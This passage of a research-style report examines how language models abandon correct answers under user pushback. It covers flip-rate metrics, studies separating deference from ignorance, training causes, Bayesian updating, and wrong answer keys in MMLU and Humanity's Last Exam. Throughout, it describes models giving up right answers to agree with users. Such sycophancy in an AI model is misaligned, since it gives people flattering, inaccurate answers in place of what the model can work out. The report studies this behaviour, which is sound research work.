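| Right at first | 130 | 40 | 170 |
| Wrong at first | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 142 | 58 | 200 |

The flip rate is 40/170, or 23.5%. Accuracy falls from 170/200, or 85%, to 142/200, or 71%. The fall of 14 points is smaller than the damage, because the 40 lost answers cost 20 points and the 12 justified revisions win back 6. In general, if A is the first accuracy, f the flip rate and c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, then

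accuracy after the rebuttal = A(1 − f) + (1 − A)c.

Here c is 12/30, or 40%. Another model could also fall from 85% to 71% by losing 28 correct answers and correcting no wrong ones. Its flip rate would be only 16.5%, but the two accuracies alone would not show this difference.

Even the 12 corrections may not show much. If the rebuttal says only that the answer is wrong, a model that switches at random to one of the other three options will be right a third of the time, which gives about 10 corrections out of 30 without any knowledge of the subject. If the rebuttal argues for the right option, a model that always adopts the option argued for will correct all 30. Corrections are informative only when compared with the flip rate for the same kind of rebuttal.

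### Disagreement without an argument

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tested the simplest kind of rebuttal, one that contains no argument. They asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, each with a single correct answer. They then continued each conversation in separate branches, one with "Are you sure?" and another with "You are wrong!" Both messages were sent whether the first answer was right or wrong, so the results include justified revisions. The flip rates in the table are the share of initially correct answers that the model abandoned after the challenge.

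| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": lost / corrected | Flip rate | "You are wrong!": lost / corrected | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 / 7 | 1% | 14 / 11 | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 / 6 | 54% | 30 / 11 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 / 10 | 7% | 93 / 11 | 71% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 73 | 6 / 12 | 8% | 14 / 18 | 19% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with almost the same accuracy. GPT-5.2 gave up more than half of its correct answers when asked whether it was sure, and far fewer when told that it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept most of its correct answers when asked whether it was sure, but gave up a large share of them when told that it was wrong. The ranking of the two models therefore reverses depending on which message the tester uses.

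The smallest numbers in the table deserve less weight. There was no branch in which the model simply tried the question again, so ordinary variation between attempts might explain changes as few as Gemini 3 Pro's two losses and seven corrections, though it can hardly explain 93 losses against 11 corrections.

Saadat and Nemzer combine the results into a score from 0 to 100. Each item earns one point for a right answer before the rebuttal and one for a right answer after it. They divide the total by four, which makes the score the average of the accuracy before and after the rebuttal. It treats a lost answer and a corrected one alike, although the benchmark was meant to distinguish them, so the counts in the table are more useful. After "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 scores 50 and Llama-4-Scout 38, even though GPT-5.2 abandoned 54% of its correct answers and Llama-4-Scout 8%.

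In a third branch, the researchers asked each model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100. They added the rating if the answer was right, subtracted it if wrong, and averaged over the 200 questions. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest result, +69.0, which they interpreted as well-aligned confidence. But a model with 169 right and 31 wrong answers that gave a confidence of 100 every time would get (169 − 31) × 100 / 200 = 69.0. Gemini 3 Pro's result is therefore no evidence that it was less confident when it was wrong.

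The two less stable models do better on the same calculation. If they had always stated a confidence of 100, GPT-5.2 would have scored +33 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 +31. They actually scored +42.7 and +39.4, so their stated confidence carried some information about which answers were right. They still gave up many correct answers when challenged.

### Pressure over several turns

Users may also repeat an objection or argue over several messages. *Study*, a September 2026 account from University of Arizona News, describes an experiment with false statements repeated over long conversations. The seven models tested were DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3-70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm the false statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more susceptible on obscure topics. Some models accepted a statement, rejected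 it and then accepted it again, a pattern the researchers named *reverberation*.

Reverberation makes a test's result depend on when the tester stops. If a model rejects a false claim on the first, third and fifth turns but accepts it on the second and fourth, it passes a five-turn test and fails a four-turn one. A tester can avoid this by recording every turn and reporting both the first concession and the final answer.

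Four of the seven models corrected all their errors when given a second chance. This is encouraging, though a second chance may itself be a hint that the first answer was wrong. Marvin Slepian, the study's senior author, says the same weaknesses have persisted through three years of work. The newest of the seven models dates from January 2025, so the experiment cannot show whether those weaknesses persist in the models of late 2026.

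UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London presented a more recent report, on climate questions, at the COP31 climate conference on 16 November 2026. Researchers tested up to 33 leading models in 13 languages (allAfrica, 2026). The models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly (Kitson, 2026, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*). Under sustained pressure, their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 points (Das, *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*), and about eight in ten of the concessions came at the first sign of disagreement.

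If the fall began from the same 90%, the models lost at least 34% to 39% of their correct answers, and more if they also corrected some wrong ones. A test with a single rebuttal would have found about four fifths of the concessions on these questions. The rest came in later turns.

A remaining difficulty is that every flip rate depends on how persuasive the rebuttals are, so two tests with different rebuttals are hard to compare. Wang, Yu and Zhang address this with a method from educational testing called the Rasch model. They build items by combining factual questions with persuasion tactics, then place models and items on a single scale. If θ is a model's ability to resist and β is the difficulty of an item, then

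P(the model passes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes half the time, and a model two units above it passes 88% of the time. In principle, this lets testers give weak and strong models different items and still compare them. But the method assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for every model. Saadat and Nemzer's two messages violate that assumption, because "Are you sure?" was harder for GPT-5.2 and "You are wrong!" was harder for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A single scale might still work for similar rebuttals.

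### Deciding when a free-text reply gives way

When a model must end its reply with a letter, a program can check whether the answer changed. Grading free text requires a rule for what counts as a change. Suppose a model has correctly explained that an egg cooks slowly on a mountain because water boils at a lower temperature there, and the user insists that the cold air is to blame. If the model replies that the user has a good point but the boiling point is still the reason, it has kept its answer. If it replies that both causes matter, or that it depends on the mountain, two careful graders could disagree about whether the answer changed.

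The rule for counting failures can double the failure rate. In the 2023 debates, Wang, Yue and Sun counted a failure only when both sides agreed on a wrong answer, so a debate that ended without agreement was a success. On the three common-sense tests, they also counted debates that ended in "it depends" as successes, because most of those questions seemed to have no definite answer. When they counted these endings as failures instead, ChatGPT's failure rate rose from 22.8% to 50.2% on StrategyQA, from 46.5% to 70.4% on CommonsenseQA 2.0, and from 30.0% to 49.8% on Creak.

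An example from Wang, Yue and Sun shows how hard it can be to tell a concession from a sensible qualification. The question was whether nurses need to locate a vein before giving a flu shot, and the recorded answer was no. ChatGPT first answered no but ended by agreeing that it depends on the patient. Flu shots go into the muscle or the skin, never a vein, so this looks more like a concession, though Wang, Yue and Sun thought the question had no definite answer.

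Nikeghbal and colleagues counted expressions such as "good point" and "I apologize" and found about six times as many in replies that flipped as in replies that held. Because some replies that kept the right answer also contained these phrases, the researchers used them only to describe the replies and scored the replies by their final letter.

A model's tone can also make its answers hard to grade. According to University of Arizona News, DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable of the seven models mostly because it tended to answer sarcastically, and the researchers could not reliably interpret those answers. Its ranking may reflect the scoring as much as how easily the model is persuaded.

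A sensible scoring rule is based on the answer a reply ends on, however polite the reply is, and counts hedged replies separately from clear switches to a wrong answer. If a model gives 100 correct answers, then switches to a wrong answer on 20 and hedges on another 15 when challenged, its flip rate is 20% if only clear switches count and 35% if hedges count too. Publishing both figures lets readers compare the result with tests that used either rule. Requiring the model to end with a single letter avoids having to classify hedged replies, but it hides hedging that a user would see in a real conversation.

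### Stability when models reason first

Nikeghbal and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes to make the models comparable. The models could still write out some reasoning in their replies, and their replies were longer when they kept the correct answer (about 1,800 characters) than when they gave it up (about 1,150). Working through the argument may have helped the models reject it, or a refutation may take more words than an agreement.

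Models that reason can still give up correct answers when challenged. ChatGPT had worked through problems step by step before it lost debates about them. Nikeghbal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li, Krishnan and Padman, which found that self-doubt and social conformity were common failures in reasoning models under repeated attack. Saadat and Nemzer do not state how much reasoning their four models did, so their results cannot show how much reasoning helps.

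The specific rates also become outdated quickly. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 have had several successors, including GPT-6 Astra, and the 23.4% flip rate for GPT-5.1 without its reasoning mode cannot be used as an estimate for a newer model that reasons at length before it replies.

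## Whether giving way shows ignorance or deference

A high flip rate looks like proof that a model never understood its correct answers. The argument behind that conclusion has three premises.

1. Someone who understands why an answer is right can see what is wrong with a bad objection to it.
2. Someone who sees what is wrong with an objection keeps the answer.
3. The model had the right answer, met a bad objection and dropped the answer.

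If all three are true, the model did not understand why its answer was right. The experiments on answer stability support the third premise.

The first premise is plausible for crude objections, such as the claim that 66 brownies are really 660, but less plausible for clever ones. Zeno argued that a fast runner can never overtake a slow one with a head start, because the fast runner must first reach every point the slow one has already left. People knew that runners overtake each other long before they could say where the argument fails. A flip caused by the most persuasive of many wrong arguments is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than a flip caused by a crude one.

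The second premise is the more doubtful one for language models. An employee may agree with a manager's wrong sum while knowing it is wrong, and a model's final answer may likewise depend on who is asking as well as on what the model can work out. If a model changes its answer because of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the evidence, it may still have been able to refute the objection.

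Sycophancy in this sense is about the verdict, not the tone. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, had a language model rewrite people's replies to requests for moral advice so that they acknowledged the other person's view more warmly. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, yet the rewritten replies scored higher on common measures of "social sycophancy".

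### The same arguments in two settings

Ignorance and deference predict different results when the same model is shown the same dispute outside a conversation. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) used this difference to tell them apart. Eight models answered 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and wrote out their reasoning. The study then challenged each model with another model's reasoning for a different answer to the same question. These arguments were therefore honest attempts at the question, unlike the deliberately misleading ones in some flip-rate tests. The challenged model had been right in roughly half of the pairs, and in the rest the challenge argued for the correct option.

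Each pair of arguments then appeared in two settings. In the first, the model received its own answer followed by a user's message containing the opposing reasoning, and gave a final answer. In the second, it received the question and both answers side by side in a new conversation, and was asked which was correct. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model chose the opposing answer.

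| Model | Right at first: rebuttal | Right at first: side by side | Wrong at first: rebuttal | Wrong at first: side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5 | 22.3 | 45.6 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5 | 13.4 | 49.0 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8 | 16.3 | 48.1 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5 | 56.1 | 80.3 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8 | 35.7 | 46.6 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3 | 43.4 | 91.6 | 69.7 |
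| Llama-4-Maverick | 49.6 | 25.7 | 80.6 | 55.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.7 | 35.5 | 89.1 | 71.3 |
| Average | 45.2 | 31.1 | 66.4 | 55.7 |

Seven of the eight models gave up right answers more often after a rebuttal than when they judged the two arguments side by side, although DeepSeek-V3's difference could be due to chance. GPT-4o mini gave up right answers more often when judging the arguments side by side.

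The comparison isolates deference because everything relevant to the right answer, including what the model knows, is the same in both settings. Llama-4-Scout preferred the wrong argument 35.5% of the time as a judge and 66.7% of the time when the same argument came from a user. Ignorance could explain the first figure but not the increase. On average, the conversation accounts for 14 of the 45 points, or about a third of the right answers that models gave up. The other two thirds might reflect gaps in knowledge, or arguments good enough to mislead a competent judge.

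The isolation is imperfect, however. In their published prompts, Kim and Khashabi told the judge to analyse both lines of reasoning before concluding, but told the model receiving the rebuttal to answer with a single letter. Some of the difference may come from the chance to reason first. A third setting, in which the model receives the rebuttal and can analyse it before answering, would separate the two effects. The rebuttal also always came last, so a general tendency to follow the most recent text would look the same as deference.

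### Detailed reasoning and casual wording

Kim and Khashabi also varied the rebuttal. In the formal versions, they asked the model to assess some reasoning and take its own earlier analysis into account. The casual versions imitated a user's short remarks. The figures are averages over the eight models.

| Rebuttal | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
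| Formal, half of the reasoning removed | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Formal, answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| Casual, names one point of disagreement | 38.1% | 58.8% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |

Formal rebuttals that contained more reasoning persuaded models more often, whether or not the reasoning was sound. This is compatible with models weighing arguments, sometimes badly. The quality of the reasoning mattered too. A separate model scored both arguments in 319 of the disputes on a 25-point scale. On average, the rebuttal scored 0.9 points higher than the original reasoning when the challenged model changed its answer, and 2.6 points lower when it didn't.

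The casual remarks are harder to reconcile with ignorance. "The answer should be C" contains no argument, yet it persuaded models more often than a page of reasoning did. The formal answer-only message carries the same information, a single letter, but DeepSeek-V3 dropped 3.0% of its right answers after that message and 69.5% after the casual one. A model might take "should be" as a correction from someone who holds the answer key, or as an instruction to reply C. In either case the model would be deferring to the user, which is little evidence that it could not have defended its answer.

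### Arguments from the model itself, or from nobody

A model can also defer to reasoning attributed to it. Nikeghbal and colleagues showed seven models the same wrong arguments, once without attribution and once with a note saying that the model had produced the reasoning in an earlier session on the same question. The note raised every model's flip rate, by 7.1 percentage points on average. Qwen3.5-4B's rose most, from 64.3% to 83.0%, and GPT-5.1's rose from 23.4% to 30.4%. Llama-3.1-8B's rose by only 0.5 points, but it was already 97.3% and had almost no room to rise.

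The argument did not change, so its content can't explain these extra flips. They may still be rational. A person who learns that they worked through the same problem yesterday and reached a different answer has some reason to doubt today's. The note was misleading in this case, because the model had written the argument on instruction and had not reached the wrong answer by itself, but the model could not tell this from the prompt.

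*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) also limits the deference explanation. It compares a bare "The answer is X" with the same answer attributed to a numbered person, named peers or a panel of expert professors. Most of the conformity was already present with the bare statement. Evidently, a statement in the prompt can pull a model's answer towards it even when there is no speaker to defer to. This suggestibility is a third explanation, and it would also account for part of what Kim and Khashabi observed.

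### How training can produce deference

Developers usually refine a chat model using people's preferences. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to write replies that the second model scores highly. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the second model learns to give those replies higher scores, and the chat model learns to agree more often.

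Some evidence supports the first link in that chain. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis of Anthropic's preference data, which found that matching the user's views was among the features that best predicted which reply people preferred. Both people and models that predict their preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one. The later links are less certain. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), most earlier evidence was observational and could not separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the training algorithm.

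Developers of some open models publish a copy from each stage of training, so researchers can see when sycophancy appears. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3 7B more than doubled during direct preference optimization, which trains a model directly on preferred and rejected replies. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how often models agreed with a user's opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy, and found that this stage added only 2.2 points in OLMo 3. The largest increase, 11.7 points, came afterwards, when training rewarded answers that a program can check. In the two other model families it tested, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, most of the increase came before preference training.

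The two studies used different tests of agreement, which may be why they point to different stages of OLMo 3's training. Preference training probably increases deference in some models, but it can't be the only cause, and removing it would not by itself produce a model that keeps its answers when challenged.

### What a rational reasoner would do

Sometimes a disagreement is a good reason to change an answer, and probability theory gives a way to tell when. Let L be the number of times likelier the objection is if the answer is wrong than if it is right. Bayes' rule then gives

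odds that the answer is right, after the objection = odds before / L.

At 90% confidence, the odds that the answer is right are 9 to 1. An objection that is equally likely whether the answer is right or wrong has L = 1 and should not change the reasoner's confidence. An objection that is twice as likely when the answer is wrong reduces the odds to 4.5 to 1, or about 82% confidence (4.5/5.5), so the reasoner should give the same answer but be somewhat less sure of it. Only an objection more than nine times as likely when the answer is wrong would push confidence below one half.

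The same objection can justify giving up a weaker belief. At 60% confidence the odds are 1.5 to 1, and L = 2 lowers them to 0.75 to 1, or 43%. If one other option then has most of the remaining probability, the reasoner should switch. Four independent objections with L = 2 would also lower 90% confidence to 36%, but a user who repeats one objection four times adds almost no evidence after the first.

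If a tester disputes every answer, right or wrong, the likelihood ratio L of each objection is 1, but the model has no way to detect this. Real users presumably object more often to wrong answers. If they disputed 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, L would be 6. Even on that generous assumption, a bare "You are wrong!" should reduce 90% confidence only to 60%, which is still enough to keep the answer.

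Models partly follow this pattern. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google whether the narrator in each of 240 short moral stories had acted wrongly. A simulated user then expressed a fairly confident opposite opinion. Huang and Zhang measured the opinion's effect by subtracting the verdict changes that occurred in a control, where the same conversation continued without the opinion. Across ten models, the effect was about 40 points larger on stories where a model's repeated answers were divided than on those where all 21 answers had agreed. This is the right direction, since weaker beliefs should move more. But even on stories where all 21 of its answers had agreed, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 17.5 points more often than in the control.

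Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, directly compared models with Bayes' rule. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer because they had already chosen it, which made them reluctant to change it. They also gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice. The same model can therefore keep an answer too firmly until someone criticises it, and then give it up too easily.

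### Stubbornness and selective revision

*Stubbornness* is the tendency to keep an answer regardless of the evidence against it. It is the opposite fault to sycophancy, but a completely stubborn model would get the best possible score on a flip-rate test, zero, because it never changes its answer.

A better measure compares justified revisions with unjustified flips to test whether a model revises selectively. The simplest version subtracts the flip rate from the share of wrong answers corrected. If every rebuttal of a wrong answer argues for the right one, a model that always gives in scores zero (100 − 100), as does one that never gives in (0 − 0). Only a model that distinguishes good rebuttals from bad ones scores well above zero.

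Kim and Khashabi's models averaged about 25 points when they judged the arguments side by side, 21 after a rebuttal with full reasoning and 17 after "The answer should be C". The conversation thus made models much readier to change their answers but only slightly worse at telling which answers to change. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 had the same score of 26 as judges, though one dropped 80% of its right answers after a full rebuttal and the other 24%. Each model judged its own set of disputes, so the match is only approximate. It still suggests that the large gap between their flip rates reflects willingness to yield more than knowledge. (The subtraction has a weakness of its own: a model that changes nearly everything has little room left for a difference between the two rates.)

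A model may change its answer to correct a mistake or to defer to the user, and results on arithmetic show both. Huang and Zhang had six models track two counters through many rounds of calculation and say whether one of them had passed a threshold. When a user expressed a fairly confident opposite opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. It usually responded to polite pressure by redoing the calculation. Only 15% of its replies contained visible working when there was no objection, compared with 70% to 91% under four of the six polite objections, and most of those replies with working ended on the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points, and when its reply to the same opinion contained no working, it flipped 98% of the time. Sonnet's corrections and Haiku's capitulations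 would be indistinguishable in a single flip rate.

Written working can also make a model less likely to give up a wrong answer. When the researchers replaced Sonnet's earlier answer with a full derivation containing a planted error, Sonnet abandoned the wrong result less often under challenge than when it saw only the wrong number. The rate fell by 29 points for one kind of challenge and 41 points for the other.

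Training against sycophancy can have a similar drawback. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. If a model was right, a simulated user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. If it was wrong, it received a reference note with evidence for the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its right answers under pressure alone and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones when shown evidence. Qwen3-8B was much more selective, giving up 17.1% and correcting 53.7%.

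The researchers then trained the models to keep right answers under pressure. In nine of the twelve cases where this worked, the models also became worse at accepting at least one form of evidence. On a fact-checking test, the training cut Llama-3.1-8B's rate of unjustified flips by 33 points, but it also cut the rate of justified revisions by about 50, so reporting only the flip rate would have made the training look like a clear success.

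In the same study, all four models corrected fewer wrong answers when the evidence came as the user's own claim ("I think ...") than when it came as a reference note. If the models were simply deferring to the user, they should have done the reverse. It is reasonable to trust a reference note more than a user's opinion, so the same models can give users too much weight when they assert something wrong and still give them less weight than a document when they supply good evidence.

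### When medical evidence overturns an answer

If a model's stability depends on what it knows, the clearest sign would be that its wrong answers give way to evidence more often than its right ones. In *Unanimously Wrong* (October 2026), Wang, Wang and Yang tested this on medical questions, using answers that looked equally certain. Their system asks one model the same question eight times. With Qwen3-8B, all eight answers agreed immediately on 746 questions from MedQA, a test based on medical exams, and 100 of these unanimous answers were wrong.

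The researchers had the model write search queries for evidence against its own answer, used them to retrieve medical documents, and asked it the question eight more times with the documents provided. The prompt invited the model to play devil's advocate and said it could, but didn't have to, change its answer. An answer counted as flipped if the majority no longer supported it. Across three medical tests, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers flipped, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones.

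Control experiments on MedQA indicate that the content of the documents changed the answers, and that deference is an unlikely explanation. Without any documents, the devil's-advocate instruction flipped none of the 746 answers, and irrelevant documents flipped only 1% of the wrong ones. With a neutral instruction, the real counter-evidence still flipped 12.0% of wrong answers and 3.6% of correct ones.

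This selectivity might come from the model's medical knowledge, which helps it reject a poor challenge to a correct answer. It might also come from the documents, since a medical library presumably contains better evidence against false claims than against true ones. Either way, it is much closer to rational reasoning than giving in to "The answer should be C" is. The selectivity varies between models. Llama-3.1-8B flipped 54.2% of its wrong unanimous answers on one test, but up to 28.3% of its correct ones.

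Selective revision can still lower accuracy, because most of the unanimous answers were right to begin with. With the neutral instruction, 12 of the 100 wrong MedQA answers flipped, as did about 23 of the 646 correct ones. A flip raised the probability that the original answer was wrong from 13% to about 34%, which is a good reason to ask a doctor. But a system that adopted every new answer would have lost about 23 right answers and gained at most 12.

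## Whether models notice that an answer key or a question is wrong

Measuring flip rates and justified revisions depends on a correct answer key. If the key is wrong, a model that drops the keyed answer after a good objection has corrected itself, but the test counts the change as a mistake. But wrong keys are useful for telling a model that can work out the answer, and so gives a different one from the key, from a model that has only memorised the benchmark and repeats its errors.

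### Five flaws and how common they are

Reports of faulty MMLU items go back to 2023, when the YouTube channel AI Explained found some while running its own system on the test. *Broken Benchmark MMLU*, a forum post about the channel's findings, lists missing context, ambiguous options and wrong answers. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) measured how common such flaws are. Fourteen experts examined 100 random items from each of the 57 subjects and traced them to their original source where they could. They checked, in order, whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the key named that option. The 5,700 labelled items make up the MMLU-Redux dataset.

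| Flaw | What goes wrong | Example or likely cause in MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | The item lacks information or makes no sense as written | An econometrics item refers to an "equation 16" that it does not include |
| Unclear options | The options are garbled, irrelevant or hard to tell apart | In some chemistry items, part of the question became option A and option D disappeared |
| No correct option | Nothing on the list is right | Someone may have cut five options to four and dropped the right one |
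| Several correct options | Two or more options are right, but the key names only one | One option is a synonym of the keyed answer |
| Wrong key | One option is right, but the key names another | The source gives B and MMLU records C |

An answer can also be right when the question is written and become *outdated* later. MMLU-Redux has no separate category for such answers, although Gema and colleagues mention accounting questions that could expire when standards change and machine-learning questions based on past knowledge.

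Virology was the worst subject, with flaws in 57 of its 100 sampled items. Roughly 30 had a wrong key and about 15 had an unclear question. Many of the wrong keys were for simple questions, such as what a pandemic is, so Gema and colleagues suspect that the errors arose when the items were copied from a textbook. Logical fallacies had flaws in 26% of its items and college chemistry in more than 20%.

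Across all subjects, more than 9% of the sampled items were flawed, but the sample gave small subjects as much weight as large ones. The estimate for the whole of MMLU is 6.49%. Some of these flaws are a matter of judgement. Three annotators checked five of the worst subjects, and their agreement on whether an item was flawed ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement for virology was 0.67, so another panel might well get a figure other than 57%.

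### What wrong keys do to a score

Let e be the share of items with a wrong key, a the model's accuracy on the sound items, and m the share of wrong-key items on which the model picks the keyed option anyway. Then

score = (1 − e)a + em.

If 6% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that knows everything (a = 1, m = 0) scores 94%, while a model that has memorised the key scores 100%.

| Model | Right on sound items | Matches wrong keys | Score |
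|---|---|---|---|
| Knows everything | 100% | 0% | 94.0% |
| Has memorised the whole key | 100% | 100% | 100.0% |
| Knows 97%, has memorised nothing | 97% | 0% | 91.2% |
| Knows 92%, has memorised the wrong keys | 92% | 100% | 92.5% |

In the last two rows, the model with less knowledge gets the higher score, so contamination can reverse a ranking as well as inflate scores.

The 94% ceiling applies only to wrong keys. When two options are right, a perfect model that picks between them at random still earns the point half the time, and when a question is unclear, it can often guess what the examiner meant. This fits the virology results, where ten leading models of 2024 scored 55–60% overall and 86–93% on the clean items. Those scores imply that the models matched the key on about a third of the flawed items. In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on flawed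 items as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues take this as possible evidence of memorisation, though lucky guesses at the examiner's intention would also contribute.

Removing the flawed virology items moved Llama 3.1 405B from 16th place to joint first, but only 43 clean items remained, and the whole range of scores, from 86% to 93%, amounts to three questions. In the same comparison, GPT-4's score on human sexuality fell from 91% to 43% when only the clean items counted. That could happen only if more than four fifths of the items were flawed, so a fault in the scoring is much more likely. The ceiling that flawed items put on scores is a better reason to clean a benchmark than these changes in rank.

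### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Wrong answer keys are a worse problem in harder exams, because fewer people can check the answers. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) had answers that directly conflicted with published research. The exam's organisers then reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. That figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question.

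One disputed question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The recorded answer is oganesson. People have made only five atoms of it, theory predicts that it would be a solid, and published lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

The way the organisers chose questions helps explain the high error rate. They told reviewers not to worry about verifying a full solution if it would take more than five minutes. They also filtered out questions that models could already answer, which raises the share of wrong keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes those 760 and leaves 190. It keeps all 50 questions with a wrong key, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

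In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 published questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted it eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. They found that 668 questions needed no change. Two independent teams of experts then proposed repairs for the faulty ones, and the final version contains 1,143 repaired questions. The remaining 689 are in a separate set because their validity is still uncertain. The repairs address problems ranging from wrong answers to garbled notation, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong answer keys.

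Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose original question or answer was wrong. If the whole gain came from those items, they would make up about a sixth to a third of the exam, a range that includes both earlier estimates for chemistry and biology. Some of the gain must come from clearer questions rather than corrected keys. Models also helped find and repair the faults, which could have biased doubtful cases towards answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

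### Screening for faulty items

Experts cannot recheck every item of every benchmark, so researchers look for ways to choose which items to check first. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) does this with statistics on many models' answers to each item. As in school testing, strong candidates should do better than weak ones on a sound item. If the five best models all choose C, the five worst choose A, and the key says A, the weaker models score better on that item, and an error in the key is a likely cause.

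The method cannot detect a wrong key if every model misses the item, because strong and weak models then do equally badly. The item looks the same as one that is too hard, unless the tester also checks which options the models chose.

Screening can also catch faults that lie outside the item. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong's summary of the same work, lists grading errors alongside ambiguous questions and wrong keys. If the right answer is 4 and the marking program rejects 4.00, the model loses a point for a correct answer. Together, these faults can greatly distort rankings. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second from the top after revision.

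### Dissent from a key the model does not see

When models are accurate enough, their disagreement with the answer key is evidence that the key may be wrong. The models answer the items as usual, without special instructions, and the tester collects the items on which none of them chooses the keyed option.

EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a preprint of 1 December 2026 in which Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used language models to look for wrong answer keys in MMLU. They gave 5,406 questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Sixty-nine questions produced *unanimous dissent*, meaning that all twelve models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. MMLU-Redux had already identified 34 of these keys as wrong. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, found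 29 more wrong keys and left six cases unresolved.

The key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases. Even if it was right in all six unresolved cases, it was still wrong in 91% of the cases where the models unanimously disagreed with it. The models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and for the other the experts preferred an option that neither the key nor the models had chosen.

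One of the items concerns the effect on US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. The key says that both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. Economists calculate GDP as

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + (exports − imports).

If an American pays a Chinese manufacturer $1,000, consumption and imports both rise by $1,000. The rise in imports lowers net exports by the same amount, so GDP does not change. The formula subtracts imports only to remove foreign goods that consumption already includes. The key's answer reflects a common mistake, which is to read this subtraction as meaning that imports reduce GDP.

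A model that chooses that answer did not get it from a memorised key, but it may have got it from a memorised textbook, since introductory courses cover this rule. A variation on the item would better distinguish recalling the rule from understanding it. Suppose an American shop imports the system for $700 and sells it for $1,000. Consumption rises by $1,000, net exports fall by $700, and GDP rises by $300, which is the shop's own contribution. A model that has memorised only the slogan "imports don't change GDP" would get this wrong.

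Dissent is much less reliable for finding all the errors. Of 85 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected, only 34 drew unanimous dissent, so the method missed 60% of them. Unanimity is a strict requirement, because the method misses an error if even one model has memorised the wrong key or makes the same mistake as the examiner. If each of twelve models independently gave the right answer to 93% of the items with a wrong key, all twelve would do so on only 42% of them (0.93 to the power of 12).

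Relaxing the rule to accept ten dissenters out of twelve would catch more wrong keys but also flag more sound items. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, used a loose version of the rule and reviewed every multiple-choice item that at most one model got right. The review confirmed two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. The other flagged items were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models could not see.

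### Why agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

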